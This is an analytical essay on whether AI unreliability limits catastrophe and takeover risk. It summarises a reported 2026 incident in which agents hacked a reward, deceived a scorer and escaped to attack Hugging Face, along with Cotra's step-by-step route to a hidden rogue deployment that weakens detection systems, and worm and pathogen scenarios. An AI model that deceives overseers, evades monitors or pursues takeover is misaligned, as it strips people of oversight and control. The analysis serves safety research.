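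The population can survive even if most copies fail. Suppose 70% of copies fail before they reproduce and the other 30% make four copies each. Each copy then leaves 1.2 successors on average, so ten copies become about 380 after 20 generations. If defenders find enough copies to cut the share that reproduces to 20%, the average falls to 0.8 and the population dies out. Defenders can therefore stop the population without finding every copy, as long as they keep the average below one.

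This calculation assumes that copies fail independently and that neither side adapts. Copies of the same agent would probably share weaknesses, so one countermeasure might stop most of them. But a copy that found a safer place to run could pass on what it had learned to the others.

The survival of badly behaved agents would matter mainly because it would give them time for many attempts at a catastrophe, not because it is one in itself. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes (2023) expects a future that contains both closely supervised AIs and out-of-control ones that seek power ruthlessly. He thinks the outcome depends on regulation and on whether attack or defence has the advantage, among other things. He leans towards pessimism about human survival but thinks reasonable people can disagree.

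### Pathogens and malware

An engineered pandemic requires skill only until the pathogen is released. Someone has to design the pathogen and produce it in a laboratory, and a mistake at one stage can ruin the next. An unreliable AI system would probably fail if it had to manage all of this alone. But while the work stays secret, nobody is trying to stop it, and a team can repeat failed experiments. Skilled people could also do most of the work themselves and use AI only where they lacked expertise, so the AI would need to be reliable only at those tasks.

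After release, an engineered pathogen spreads without anyone's help. Health authorities react, but the pathogen's maker doesn't have to respond. An AI whose time horizon is far too short for governing a country might therefore still be able to cause a pandemic. A deliberate pandemic needs more planning than a careless accident does, but much less than a lasting seizure of power. It also wouldn't give lasting control, because the AI would still have to keep its own computers running and deal with the survivors.

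The work might not even have to be secret. Kendiukhov imagines moderately capable AIs and human sympathisers developing a "supervirus" slowly and partly in public, while the people who object have no power and the people with power are busy or unconvinced. This is an extreme case, but people who could stop such a plan would not necessarily do so.

Traditional computer worms resemble pathogens in this respect, because their authors do the skilled work in advance. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, note that such worms exploit a fixed set of weaknesses, so people can stop them by repairing those weaknesses. A worm that used AI agents could adapt as it spread, which would move some of the planning to after its release but wouldn't require a long plan. Each new machine is a separate task, and the worm can fail on most of them and still spread,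 as long as each infected machine infects more than one other on average.

Defenders may also be slow. A reader commenting on *AI worm* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, quotes the paper's statement that its worm has no single point of control that people could take offline. The reader also cites the paper's point that a patch for the weakness exploited by two destructive worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, had been available for months before either struck. If people leave known weaknesses open that long, even an unreliable attacker may have many chances to succeed.

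Attacks on infrastructure need more planning if their effects have to last. An agent that runs part of a power grid could cause a blackout with one wrong command. To keep a country without power for months, an attacker would usually have to defeat repair crews day after day, which takes reliable planning closer to what seizing a state requires than to what releasing a worm does. The exception is damage to equipment that takes months to replace, because the outage could then last without further attacks.

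### When reactions spread the harm

An opponent's reaction makes a takeover harder, but it can make a military crisis worse. Suppose an agent that analyses satellite images for one country mistakes a neighbour's exercise for preparations to attack and recommends putting missiles on alert. The neighbour's agents detect the alert and recommend the same, so the first country now has real evidence of a threat. No agent has planned beyond its own recommendation. The danger comes partly from the first agent's unreliability, and safety depends on whether people have time to check its original claim and actually do so.

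Faster agents could make false warnings more dangerous even if the agents made fewer mistakes. If officers have an hour to check each warning, they may catch nearly all the false ones. If the other side's agents cut that time to five minutes, a smaller number of false warnings could do more harm.

In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) describes his median scenario for an AI catastrophe, which has no single cause. Several dangers grow at the same time, while companies and governments act under time pressure and respond rationally to their incentives. The dangers include war, deliberate misuse, a power grab by a company or a country, and a takeover by AI, any of which could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Hobbhahn compares the likely atmosphere to the Cold War and the beginning of the First World War.

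Catastrophes differ in how much planning they need. A war could start by mistake, while a company that wanted to rule a country would still need a long plan. But governments close to war might overlook a rogue deployment, or refuse to share what they knew about it, so a takeover could then succeed with less reliable planning.

A financial cascade also spreads through reactions, though the traders involved are mostly trying to make money rather than stop one another. The only detailed example in the literature discussed here is a fictional scenario in *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025). In 2028, a minor bug at an internet provider leads companies' agents to move their services to other cloud firms. Agents at those firms mistake the surge for a cyberattack and restrict access. Companies switch to their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power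 utilities impose blackouts. Meanwhile, millions of small investors' agents trade to profit from the disorder, which drives share prices up and down.

In the story, stock markets lose trillions of dollars and hundreds of people die, although every agent does what it is meant to do. More reliable agents would not help much, because the harm comes from how their individually sensible actions combine. People end the crisis by closing all the markets and repairing the computer systems.

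Fiction can show only that such a sequence is conceivable. Even this sequence would fall short of mass death or societal breakdown. A financial crash would probably have to interrupt supplies of food, medicine or electricity for a long time to cause either. Authorities also have an unusually good way to stop a crash, since they can close the market, and they have no equivalent for an epidemic.

### Defective work that people trust

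AI can also contribute to a catastrophe by giving people bad work that they mistake for good work. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth (2025) calls such work "slop" and argues that it is more likely than scheming by the first very powerful systems to lead to human extinction or disempowerment.

In Wentworth's story, an AI company builds a system of roughly human ability and asks it how to make superintelligence safe. The system produces an answer that looks fine but is wrong. The company's researchers don't notice, because they have worked only on weaker systems and can't test the answer without building a superintelligence, which might kill them. They adopt the answer and use AI to build more powerful AI. If anyone later realises that the problem remains unsolved, it is too late.

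A system can produce slop without a hidden aim, so researchers might correctly conclude that it isn't scheming and still adopt its mistaken answer. It may also flatter them by finding clever arguments for ideas they already like. Asking it to criticise its own work could produce more such arguments, because an argument that appeals to a particular group of researchers is easier to find than a real solution.

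On this route, the AI that does the safety work doesn't have to carry out a long plan, defeat an opponent or maintain anything. One mistake that the reviewers miss may be enough. The superintelligence that comes later does have to be reliable, because it is the system that takes control, so a catastrophe that began as an accident ends as a deliberate takeover. Errors help protect people from today's agents, but errors in safety work could expose people to later systems that are far more reliable.

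It also answers Carlsmith's point that accidents cause only passive damage. A wrong safety argument is itself passive, but it may lead people to build a system that causes active damage.

Wentworth's argument assumes that companies depend on AI for their most important safety work, that reviewers miss its errors, and that superintelligence is dangerous unless someone solves the safety problem first. It also assumes that no clear failure happens before superintelligence arrives. Wentworth considers a version with several generations of AI, each of which has to solve the problems of the next. This creates more chances for errors, but also more chances for people to find out that their methods don't work.

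Experts can still recognise some slop, as METR's staff did when models designed tests of AI systems for them. But a test of a current system is much easier to judge than a theory about a system that doesn't exist yet, and Wentworth's argument is about such theories.

A commenter discussing *Anti slop interventions* suggests that slop may simply result from limited ability, and that more powerful AI, if aligned with human aims, would help people make fewer mistakes. If so, slop should become less of a problem as systems improve. The dangerous period would be when AI can already persuade reviewers but can't yet solve the problem it was given. Nobody has measured how long this period would last. Wentworth's ranking of slop above scheming is also a judgement, and he later wrote that he and his main critic had not fully debated how likely scheming is.

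The same thing could happen outside AI companies. Suppose that electricity firms replace most of their engineers with agents, which write the rules for when power stations disconnect from the grid. The rules pass every test, but none of the tests covers a rare combination of weather and demand. When that combination occurs, dozens of stations disconnect at once, and few people are left who know how to restart them. The agents could be entirely obedient and well-intentioned. By replacing their engineers, the firms trusted the agents too much and also lost most of the people who could have repaired the damage.

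People notice most bad work early. A badly designed building leaks, and customers complain about faulty software. Relying on poor AI work is most likely to become catastrophic when many organisations share a defect that stays hidden until an emergency.

### Can an accident be existential?

Carlsmith doubted that accidents would reach an existential scale, because people would notice and contain them. Others add that people would recover from whatever they failed to contain. But the table gives reasons to doubt that people would always notice and contain the harm. Slop looks like good work, a pathogen keeps spreading after its release, and a nuclear war could be over in hours.

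In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set out the steps by which a hazard might become an existential catastrophe. The hazard has to affect the real world, spread widely, survive attempts to stop it and damage civilisation as a whole, and then preservation or recovery has to fail. They insist that each step needs its own argument, because evidence that AI could cause severe harm isn't evidence that the harm would be permanent.

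Extinction is an especially high bar because people live in many places and in very different conditions. Even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki also count irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as existential outcomes, and both could happen with billions of people still alive.

Some accidents might also limit further harm from AI. A commenter on Kendiukhov's essay argues that AI research depends on many things working, so many kinds of disaster would stop chip factories or laboratories but leave survivors. In the commenter's example, faulty code, scams and viruses make the internet almost unusable, and people return to paper. An AI that needed the internet to do further harm would have damaged its own means of doing so. This is less reassuring if the failure also stops hospitals and food deliveries.

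### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers the fullest argument that smaller harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. The paper contrasts this accumulative hypothesis with a decisive one, in which the risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically a takeover by superintelligence. On the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) drew a similar contrast between a slow-rolling catastrophe and a sudden breakdown.

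Kasirzadeh borrows the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance starts in one part of the system and spreads to connected parts. Its effects then add to each other or feed back to where they started. The whole system may then cross a threshold beyond which a small further shock causes a large change. Kasirzadeh applies this to the economy, politics and the military. For instance, governments might increase surveillance, citizens might resist, and governments might respond with more, weakening democratic institutions each time.

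Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible, household devices are open to attack, and people have lost trust in institutions that constantly watch them. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and earlier disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Faults in AI systems spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

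This example is only partly about accidents, because coordinating attacks on three continents at once takes considerable planning. But the hypothesis doesn't require such a large trigger. If society is fragile enough, a software fault or a severe storm might trigger the catastrophe without anyone planning it. Less reliability is needed at the trigger because most of the damage has accumulated in the years before it.

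Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points out that COVID-19 quickly turned from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread fast, but weaker evidence that the harm would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered. Connections between countries also helped them share research, vaccines and medical equipment.

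Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh's scenario more broadly. He argues that it includes feedback that makes each danger worse but none that holds it back, and that it shows a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight over it. He criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), which describes people slowly losing influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and politics, for the same reasons.

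The criticism is fair about the 2040 scenario but slightly too strong about the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the hypothesis includes temporary recoveries, and she says researchers don't yet know how to tell when stabilising feedback will stop being enough. Jedlička's own account doesn't imply that public reactions would make people safer. He describes a bank that fails because its customers wrongly believe it is failing, and he expects some of the worst disruption to come from people's anticipation of advanced AI. A public reaction could restrain dangerous uses of AI, start a conflict, or both.

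### What each side must assume about recovery

Much of this dispute depends on whether people can repair damage as fast as it occurs. Suppose a society has 100 units of spare capacity, such as backup equipment, savings and public trust, and a disruption uses up ten units every six months. If people restore two units a month, the society is back to full capacity before the next disruption. If they restore only one, the society has a net loss of four units every six months and runs out in about 12 years.

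Kasirzadeh has to assume that damage outpaces repair for years and that people don't respond by repairing things faster or using less AI. Anyone who dismisses the risk from accumulated accidents has to assume that repair keeps up, even when the accidents disrupt the institutions responsible for it. No source discussed here estimates the rate of damage or the rate of repair. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations and better monitoring, and says only that there is no inherent reason to consider her hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one.

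Running out of spare capacity would also not make a collapse permanent. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Civilizational collapse* defines a collapse as a drastic fall in population or in political, economic or social complexity, across essentially the whole world for an extended period. That definition allows for eventual recovery. To show that a collapse would be existential, Kasirzadeh would have to explain why the survivors could never rebuild, despite having some of today's knowledge and tools. Greater interconnection explains why every country might collapse together, leaving no unaffected country to help, but it doesn't explain why none would recover over several centuries.

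The optimistic view depends on civilisation being able to recover more than once. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* treats recovery as a series of transitions, in which a civilisation that rebuilds may collapse again. If the chance of recovering from each collapse were 90%, the chance of recovering from five in a row would be about 59%. A society that rebuilt the same fragile systems would face the same danger again, although it might learn from the earlier collapse.

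Permanent disempowerment doesn't require a collapse. People might recover from every visible accident while handing more decisions to AI each time. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone isn't existential, since people may keep the authority to reverse it and institutions capable of doing so. It becomes existential only if every realistic way of regaining influence disappears, which can happen without any AI system planning it or even seeking power. Optimists must therefore assume that people will keep the skills and legal powers needed to take back control, and that they will notice the loss early enough to use them.

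## Whether failed takeover attempts would come first and serve as warnings

Optimists about recovery assume that people will see trouble coming in time to act, and with deliberate takeover, they might. If many AI systems wanted control and some of them planned badly, the bad planners would probably move first and fail in public. Unreliability would then protect people by spoiling the early attempts and revealing that AI systems were making them.

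### The Leeroy Jenkins argument

The pseudonymous blogger titotal named this argument after Leeroy Jenkins, a player in a well-known World of Warcraft video who charges at a group of monsters while his teammates are still planning, and gets the whole team killed. It has four premises:

1. At every level of intelligence, some minds are foolish in some respects, so some advanced AI systems will be too.
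2. If AI systems want to seize control, those that most overestimate their own readiness will attack first.
3. Most of these premature attacks will fail, and people will notice them and recognise them for what they are.
4. People will then restrict AI enough to stop the better planners.

The evidence that capable agents can be foolish comes mostly from people. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy, and at least one Nobel laureate in physics believed in psychokinesis. Titotal also imagines uploading the mind of a bricklayer who thinks the Earth is flat. The upload would be a general-purpose AI that could transform the economy, but it would fail if it tried to conquer the world. The premise is easy to accept because current agents perform so unevenly.

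Titotal supports the claim about timing with a simple simulation. Each of a thousand hostile systems needs ten years of preparation for an 80% chance of victory. The systems have to estimate this time, and their estimates vary around ten years with a standard deviation of two years. Most estimates are close, but the system with the lowest one attacks first, usually after about 3.8 years. With only ten systems, the first attack usually comes after about 7.5 years. Each estimate has an even chance of being too low, so the chance that none is too low is one in eight for three systems and less than one in a thousand for ten.

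In another version, new models appear over five years, and each needs less preparation time than the last and estimates that time more accurately. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years and is 7.6 years premature. Titotal also found settings in which the competent systems win. If models appear over 50 years and the preparation they need falls from 100 years to one, the early systems are still preparing when a later one finishes and attacks. If the earliest models need 70 years instead of 100, the first attack is premature again.

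These results depend on the systems making independent mistakes. AI companies run thousands of copies of the same model, and the copies probably misjudge things in similar ways. If 90% of the variance in the estimates were common to all thousand systems, the first attack would come after about eight years on average, compared with 3.5 if the estimates were independent. The effective number of systems is therefore closer to the number of distinct models. With 30 distinct models, the first attack would come after about six years, which is still early. The simulation doesn't estimate the chance that such an attack would succeed, and six of the ten years of preparation might be enough to make it dangerous.

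### Could a weak system wait?

A system that knew its own limits could put off a takeover attempt until it was ready. Titotal replies that waiting is dangerous too, because people might discover the plot or ban AI, or a stronger system with different aims might arrive. A system that expected to be replaced might attempt a takeover even with a tiny chance of success. For there to be no early failed attempts, every other system would also have to wait. If each of 100 independent systems had a 99% chance of waiting, the chance that all of them would wait is only 37%.

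The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 wanted a high score on a test, so their behavior can't show how a system seeking control would act, but it does give some evidence about how agents judge risks and restrain one another. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the attack's investigators, Cotra describes coordinating agents that told others when to wait and when to proceed, and the others mostly obeyed. One agent that had promised to run a risky experiment backed out after weighing the odds. A group like this could presumably restrain some of its hastier members.

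It could not restrain agents outside the group. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, agents in a separate test run found keys that the first group had left behind and used them to gain administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster. On 19 July, they set off an alarm that led OpenAI to discover its agents' part in the earlier attack. This is the closest recorded case to Leeroy Jenkins, although nobody involved was attempting a takeover.

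The first group also overestimated the defences, a mistake that titotal's simulation leaves out. Within four hours the agents had found a working way to cheat. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got their answers, so they spent five more days looking for ways to fool it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn more about the scorer. This extra work exposed the group, so a cautious system can also give itself away if its caution leads it to do a lot of unnecessary work.

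### Do people notice a failure and understand it?

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's own monitoring first detected the attack. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, didn't detect it until six days after Hugging Face had locked out the last of them. According to Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, Anthropic then searched its own records and found three similar incidents. Anthropic had to search to find these escapes, so they evidently hadn't served as warnings when they happened. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks how many other incidents nobody knows about, and whether OpenAI came forward partly because the police were already investigating.

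Noticing an incident is also much easier than understanding it. Cotra studies loss of control for a living, but until she read records from inside OpenAI, she thought that a handful of agents had broken out separately to steal answers. She found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board OpenAI never meant to exist, and that they had put most of their effort into deceiving the scorer.

People with less access disagreed about what kind of event it was. Newport (2026), in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, explained the attack by describing how ordinary groups of coding agents work, then added a note that this description gave the wrong impression of how OpenAI had launched the agents involved. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, considered the attack more a systems problem than an alignment problem and wanted accounts of it to read like air-crash reports. In *A big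 week for AI denialism*, a journalist at the technology newsletter Platformer described his surprise at the hostile replies he got when he posted on Bluesky about agents leaving notes to help later escapes.

The interpretation matters because it suggests a remedy. Someone who sees a systems problem will want better-isolated test machines, while someone who sees a step towards takeover will also want to change how companies train their models. Better isolation would have helped in July whichever view is right, but it wouldn't stop a model from trying again elsewhere.

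Digital Spirits lists several earlier incidents that drew little reaction, including an attack on nine Mexican government agencies in which AI did about 75% of the work. Human criminals directed that attack, so it was a poor warning about systems acting for themselves. Claude Mythos Preview's escape from a test environment, which Anthropic reported in April, was a much closer precedent, but the details were deep in a 244-page document. According to Digital Spirits, the July attack probably caught people's attention partly because it made a good story and partly because the AI companies themselves stressed that it mattered. If so, the public relies partly on AI companies for warnings, even though those companies have the most to lose from them.

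Titotal says a laughably bad first attack might make people complacent. He thinks this would matter only if attacks were rare, because a series of steadily better ones would be hard to misread. But people would have to recognize the attacks as a series, and they may not if one company reports a bug, another reports a malware infection and a third reports nothing.

### What people do with a warning

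Titotal expects a strong reaction even to a small disaster. The September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people and changed air travel for decades, and Chernobyl held back nuclear power despite what he considers a surprisingly low death toll.

The reaction in 2026 has been substantial but uneven. On 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its data. By September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described bipartisan alarm in Washington, although an Anthropic researcher had also just resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* relays reporters' notes from a visit by Altman to Congress, where few questions were about the attack. Altman said he wouldn't use the word "deceleration",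 but that companies needed to pace development as models became more capable.

A company that takes a warning seriously may still be unable to act on it alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that if the most safety-conscious company dropped out of the race, it would lose its influence while its competitors carried on. It could do more good by promising to slow down if its competitors did, and by lobbying the government to make them slow down.

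In *A country of alien idiots in a datacenter* (late 2025), Seth Herd expected many small failures to gradually raise public alarm. He imagines businesses giving agents work slightly beyond what they can do reliably, because an agent that does half a job may still be worth having. Some agents choose hacking, theft or manipulation as a step towards an assigned goal, and get caught because they are clumsy. Most of these cases would be reckless pursuit of a task. As the stories spread, people come to see agents as a new species that they dislike and distrust. Funding for safety research increases, and the people deciding whether to deploy dangerous systems have to face worried families and neighbours.

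One commenter objected that a company can quietly withdraw an agent that performs badly. Herd replied that a useful agent can be worth keeping even if it makes embarrassing mistakes, and that managers who have just dismissed their staff won't want to admit they were wrong.

Herd's scenario depends on people confusing incompetence with bad aims. He admits that this reasoning is flawed, since a superintelligence wouldn't make these mistakes. But he thinks people would stay worried after they learned to tell the two apart, and that they would be right to. His prediction may be optimistic, because people who feared agents for being clumsy might just as easily relax once the agents stopped being clumsy.

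He is less confident that alarm would change what AI companies do. Public pressure might harden their staff's opinions, or arrive too late. Another commenter pointed out that the public judges AI by the products it can use, while the most capable models may be secret or under national-security controls. Herd agreed that everything depended on this gap. If a company is finishing a dangerous system in private while the public sees only a clumsy shopping assistant, the warnings are about an earlier generation of AI than the dangerous one.

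### Removing only the visible failures

An AI company's most natural response to a misbehaving model is to train the misbehaviour away. Suppose a company records 1,000 training runs, and the model cheats in 100 of them. A monitor catches 90 of these, and the company deletes them and trains on the rest. This reduces cheating from 10% of the runs to about 1%, but the cheating runs that remain are the ones the monitor missed. If they earned high scores, training on them rewards the model for cheating in ways that escape detection.

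Cotra describes this problem and a slower version of it. A company may withdraw a misbehaving model and try slightly different training methods until one produces a model that shows no problem. That method may have fixed the problem or only hidden it. She recommends fixing the tasks that rewarded cheating, and keeping the tools that detect misbehaviour separate from those that give rewards. She regrets that OpenAI has permanently deactivated the main model involved in the attack, because researchers can't run the experiments that might show what caused its behaviour.

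Publicity may also do harm. *We need a global training cutoff of April 2026* raises the concern that models trained on accounts of the attack will learn from them, so every well-documented warning would also teach later systems. A reply points out that the July agents worked out what to do without such accounts. That makes a ban on the material look fairly futile, although it doesn't show that the material is harmless.

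A period without incidents is therefore hard to interpret. After a company retrains its models, fewer visible failures could mean that the models attempt takeover less often or that they hide their attempts better, and these explanations call for opposite responses.

### When weak defenders lower the bar

The Leeroy Jenkins argument depends on a gap between the first takeover attempt and the first one that could succeed. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, Kendiukhov argues that weaker defenders can lose to a less able attacker, which could close that gap. Takeover stories written to persuade sceptics tend to leave this possibility out. In titotal's simulation, the first of a thousand systems to attack does so after 3.8 years. If the defenders were weak enough to lose to a system with three years of preparation, even that first attack could succeed, so it wouldn't serve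 as a warning.

A partial answer is that systems aware of how weak the defences were would lower their own estimates, and the hastiest of them would again attack too soon. Kendiukhov's argument is strongest if attackers overestimate the defences, as the July agents did, because they will then be better prepared than necessary.

Kendiukhov also expects incompetent defenders to waste the warnings they get, by playing down early deaths and treating people who raise the alarm as a personnel problem. He cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who has said that he wrote a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" and that human resources then reproached him for it. This is one former employee's account, and the letters and inquiries that followed the July attack suggest that outside bodies are harder to ignore, at least once an incident is public.

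In the discussion of Kendiukhov's essay, a commenter who is evidently Herd combines the two views. Each generation of agents would be more competent than the last and cause more disorder, until one was just competent enough to take over. There would be plenty of warnings, but no obvious point when the failures stopped being harmless. The commenter hopes for a near miss with severe damage, which might frighten organisations into being more careful. Another commenter says that people who take low competence seriously mostly want to pause AI development, while those who oppose a pause mostly ignore the problem, so hardly anyone is looking for other remedies.

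### Cotra's forecast and its critics

Cotra doubts that the early failures will last long enough. In August 2026, after investigating the attack for METR, she wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Platformer reported that her post helped revive the debate about pacing AI development.

Cotra's 50% describes how far agents had moved toward a hidden rogue deployment, not a probability. She was comparing the attack with the reward hacking known six months earlier, when a single agent might alter a test so that its program passed. Since then, the number of agents involved, their cooperation, their ambition and their deceptiveness had all increased sharply. She thought another jump of that size could motivate agents to maintain a hidden rogue deployment. These are mostly changes in what agents try to do, so they don't measure how much more competent agents would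 have to become to succeed.

Her post and her interview describe a route from there to wider control:

1. Agents start a group of further agents inside an AI company without anyone's knowledge. It might have anything from 100 to 10,000 members and use a small share of the company's computing power.
2. The group weakens the systems that are supposed to detect it.
3. The company keeps training better models. The group recruits them, or tampers with their training data so that they favour it.
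4. The company hands more of its research and operations to AI, until the group in effect controls the company and the development of future models.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on these models, which allows the group to seize physical power.

On this route, the company supplies most of the competence. The first agents only have to survive until better planners arrive, so their short time horizons protect people mainly at the beginning. This route also gives weak systems a reason to wait. Titotal treats a stronger AI's arrival as a threat to a scheming AI, because their aims may differ, whereas Cotra expects the group to win the newcomers over. The newcomers might report the group instead, but the July agents give little cause for confidence in that, since they rarely considered telling a human and never did.

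Some of the first readers thought Cotra was predicting a takeover within six months. One listed ways AI might defeat humanity, from engineered pathogens to a robot coup, and objected that most of them wouldn't exist by then. Cotra expanded her post, and another reader explained that the six months applied only to the first step, establishing a rogue deployment. Cotra thinks leading agents will probably be capable of that by then, and she gives no date for the later steps.

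Another reader asked whether "rogue agency" was the right description, since the agents might simply have been trying very hard to finish their task. Cotra can accept most of this. In her story, the group begins as a way to help other agents cheat on impossible tasks, then comes to value its own survival because groups that preserve themselves outlast those that don't. The shift to valuing survival is the most speculative part of her account. The July agents had fixed budgets and their runs ended when they submitted their answers, so nobody has seen whether such a group would outlast its original purpose.

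The early steps also depend on how well companies protect themselves. One reader wondered why OpenAI hadn't used machines with no outside connection. Cotra agrees that the difficulty of hiding a deployment varies with a company's security, which she says she can't fully judge. Her forecast could therefore fail because companies improved their security, even if she is right about the agents.

She also thinks July may have been the clearest warning people will ever get. Those agents could do difficult things together but barely thought about humans, so they left plenty of evidence. Cotra believes this was due to circumstance. The agents planned around an automated scorer because a published paper had described one, and if the paper had described human reviewers, they might have worked just as hard at deceiving people. Nobody can check this, because the main model is gone. But the same models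 talk with users about their families and feelings every day, so ignorance of people can't have held them back.

Clear warnings come only from systems that are capable enough to do something alarming and careless enough to get caught. Titotal assumes that many systems will pass through this stage and that some will stay careless. Cotra fears that the stage will be short, because future agents will probably pay more attention to people, perhaps after companies start to use human judgement in training. Both could be right, since badly made agents might keep failing in public for years while the most capable ones, inside AI companies, learned to avoid getting caught. People would then get many warnings, but few about the systems most likely to succeed at a takeover.

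### What a failed attempt can destroy

A warning shot is useful only if people survive it well enough to respond. The attack on Hugging Face did no major damage, but 80,000 Hours points out that a target with weaker security might have fared worse. In titotal's story of how warnings might unfold, an AI that is supposed to make perfume tries to create a supervirus. The virus doesn't work as intended but still kills several thousand people. Other hostile AIs, expecting to be found out, then attack in a panic and kill hundreds more. A slightly more effective virus could have killed millions without giving the AI control of anything.

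A takeover attempt can fail and still cause a catastrophe. The incompetence that defeats an attempt can also make it more destructive, because a clumsy system may release something it can't contain. The more failures people need to see before they respond adequately, the more likely it is that one of them will be catastrophic. Suppose each failed attempt has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If people respond adequately after three attempts, the chance of a catastrophe along the way is about 6%. If they need ten, it is about 18%.

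Accidents can also serve as warnings. Titotal imagines a well-meaning logistics system that misreads a label and sends a smallpox sample to a food laboratory, starting a pandemic. He doubts that the public would care whether the AI meant harm, and expects people to restrict AI either way.

Engineers trying to prevent the next disaster would need to care whether the last one was accidental or deliberate, because a more competent system would be less likely to misread a label but more dangerous if it were hostile.

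## Laboratory measurements of how agents fail

Because it would be unsafe to test how an AI agent fails at seizing a country or running a power grid, researchers can instead give a model the same small task many times and compare its failures. If it fails the same way each time, it may have the wrong aim, whereas failures that differ from run to run may mean it is just unreliable.

### Sohl-Dickstein's survey

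This line of research began with an essay by the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023). He thought most accounts of AI takeover assumed, without saying so, that a superintelligent AI would pursue a single goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. He called this "supercoherence" and doubted it. He described people, who seem to be the most intelligent animals, as a "hot mess" whose goals change and who often sabotage themselves. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

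To test this, he recruited 14 people he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them listed 60 well-known AI models, animals and other organisms, people, and institutions. Five then ranked the whole list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence. Nobody ranked it by both, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis. Among living things, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

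Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. His raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. He had asked how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed goal, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does well on all three, but a company that skilfully pursues a hundred unrelated projects does badly on the first without necessarily undermining itself. He also pointed out that clever animals may seem less coherent because people find it harder to understand what they are doing. Crows, for example, might be as coherent as sea anemones but have plans that people don't recognise.

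Even if the survey is right, a less coherent agent isn't necessarily less dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If a new system had ten times the capability of an old one but applied only 20% of it coherently instead of 50%, it would be four times as effective. A commenter on his later work argued similarly that a nematode worm may be more coherent than a human, but a young civilisation of orcas would be much safer living next to nematodes than next to humans. Another commenter objected that the reasoning in his original essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, seemed to imply that powerful agents can't harm weaker ones.

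Sohl-Dickstein found it reassuring that incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a supercoherent AI with slightly wrong aims might seem cooperative until it turned on people. This is true of frequent failures, but a trial can easily miss rare ones.

### From opinions to measurements

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters' opinions with measurements. The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and Sohl-Dickstein was one of the authors. They used a standard formula from statistics:

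error = bias² + variance

Error is the average squared distance between an agent's results and the target. Bias is the distance from the target to the agent's average result, and variance is the average squared distance of individual results from that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it lies between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose two agents should both return 0. The first always returns 2. Its average result is 2, so its bias² is 4 and its variance is 0. The second returns +2 half the time and −2 the other half. Its average result is 0, so its bias² is 0, but each result is 2 away from that average, so its variance is 4. Both agents have an error of 4, but the first has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second has an error-incoherence of 1.

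The formula works a little differently for software, where the researchers scored each unit test, a small automatic check of the code, as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If an agent passes a test in a fraction r of its runs, its error is 1 − r, its bias² is (1 − r)² and its variance is r(1 − r). Dividing variance by error gives r, so an agent's error-incoherence on a single test is its pass rate. An agent that fails a test in 3 of 30 runs has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that fails it in 27 has 0.1. The first agent's score is the same whether its three failures have one cause or three.

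The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers used five kinds of task. For the last, the synthetic optimiser, they trained small models of their own:

| Task | What the model had to do | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science | 30 answers to each question |
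| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 30 answers to each question |
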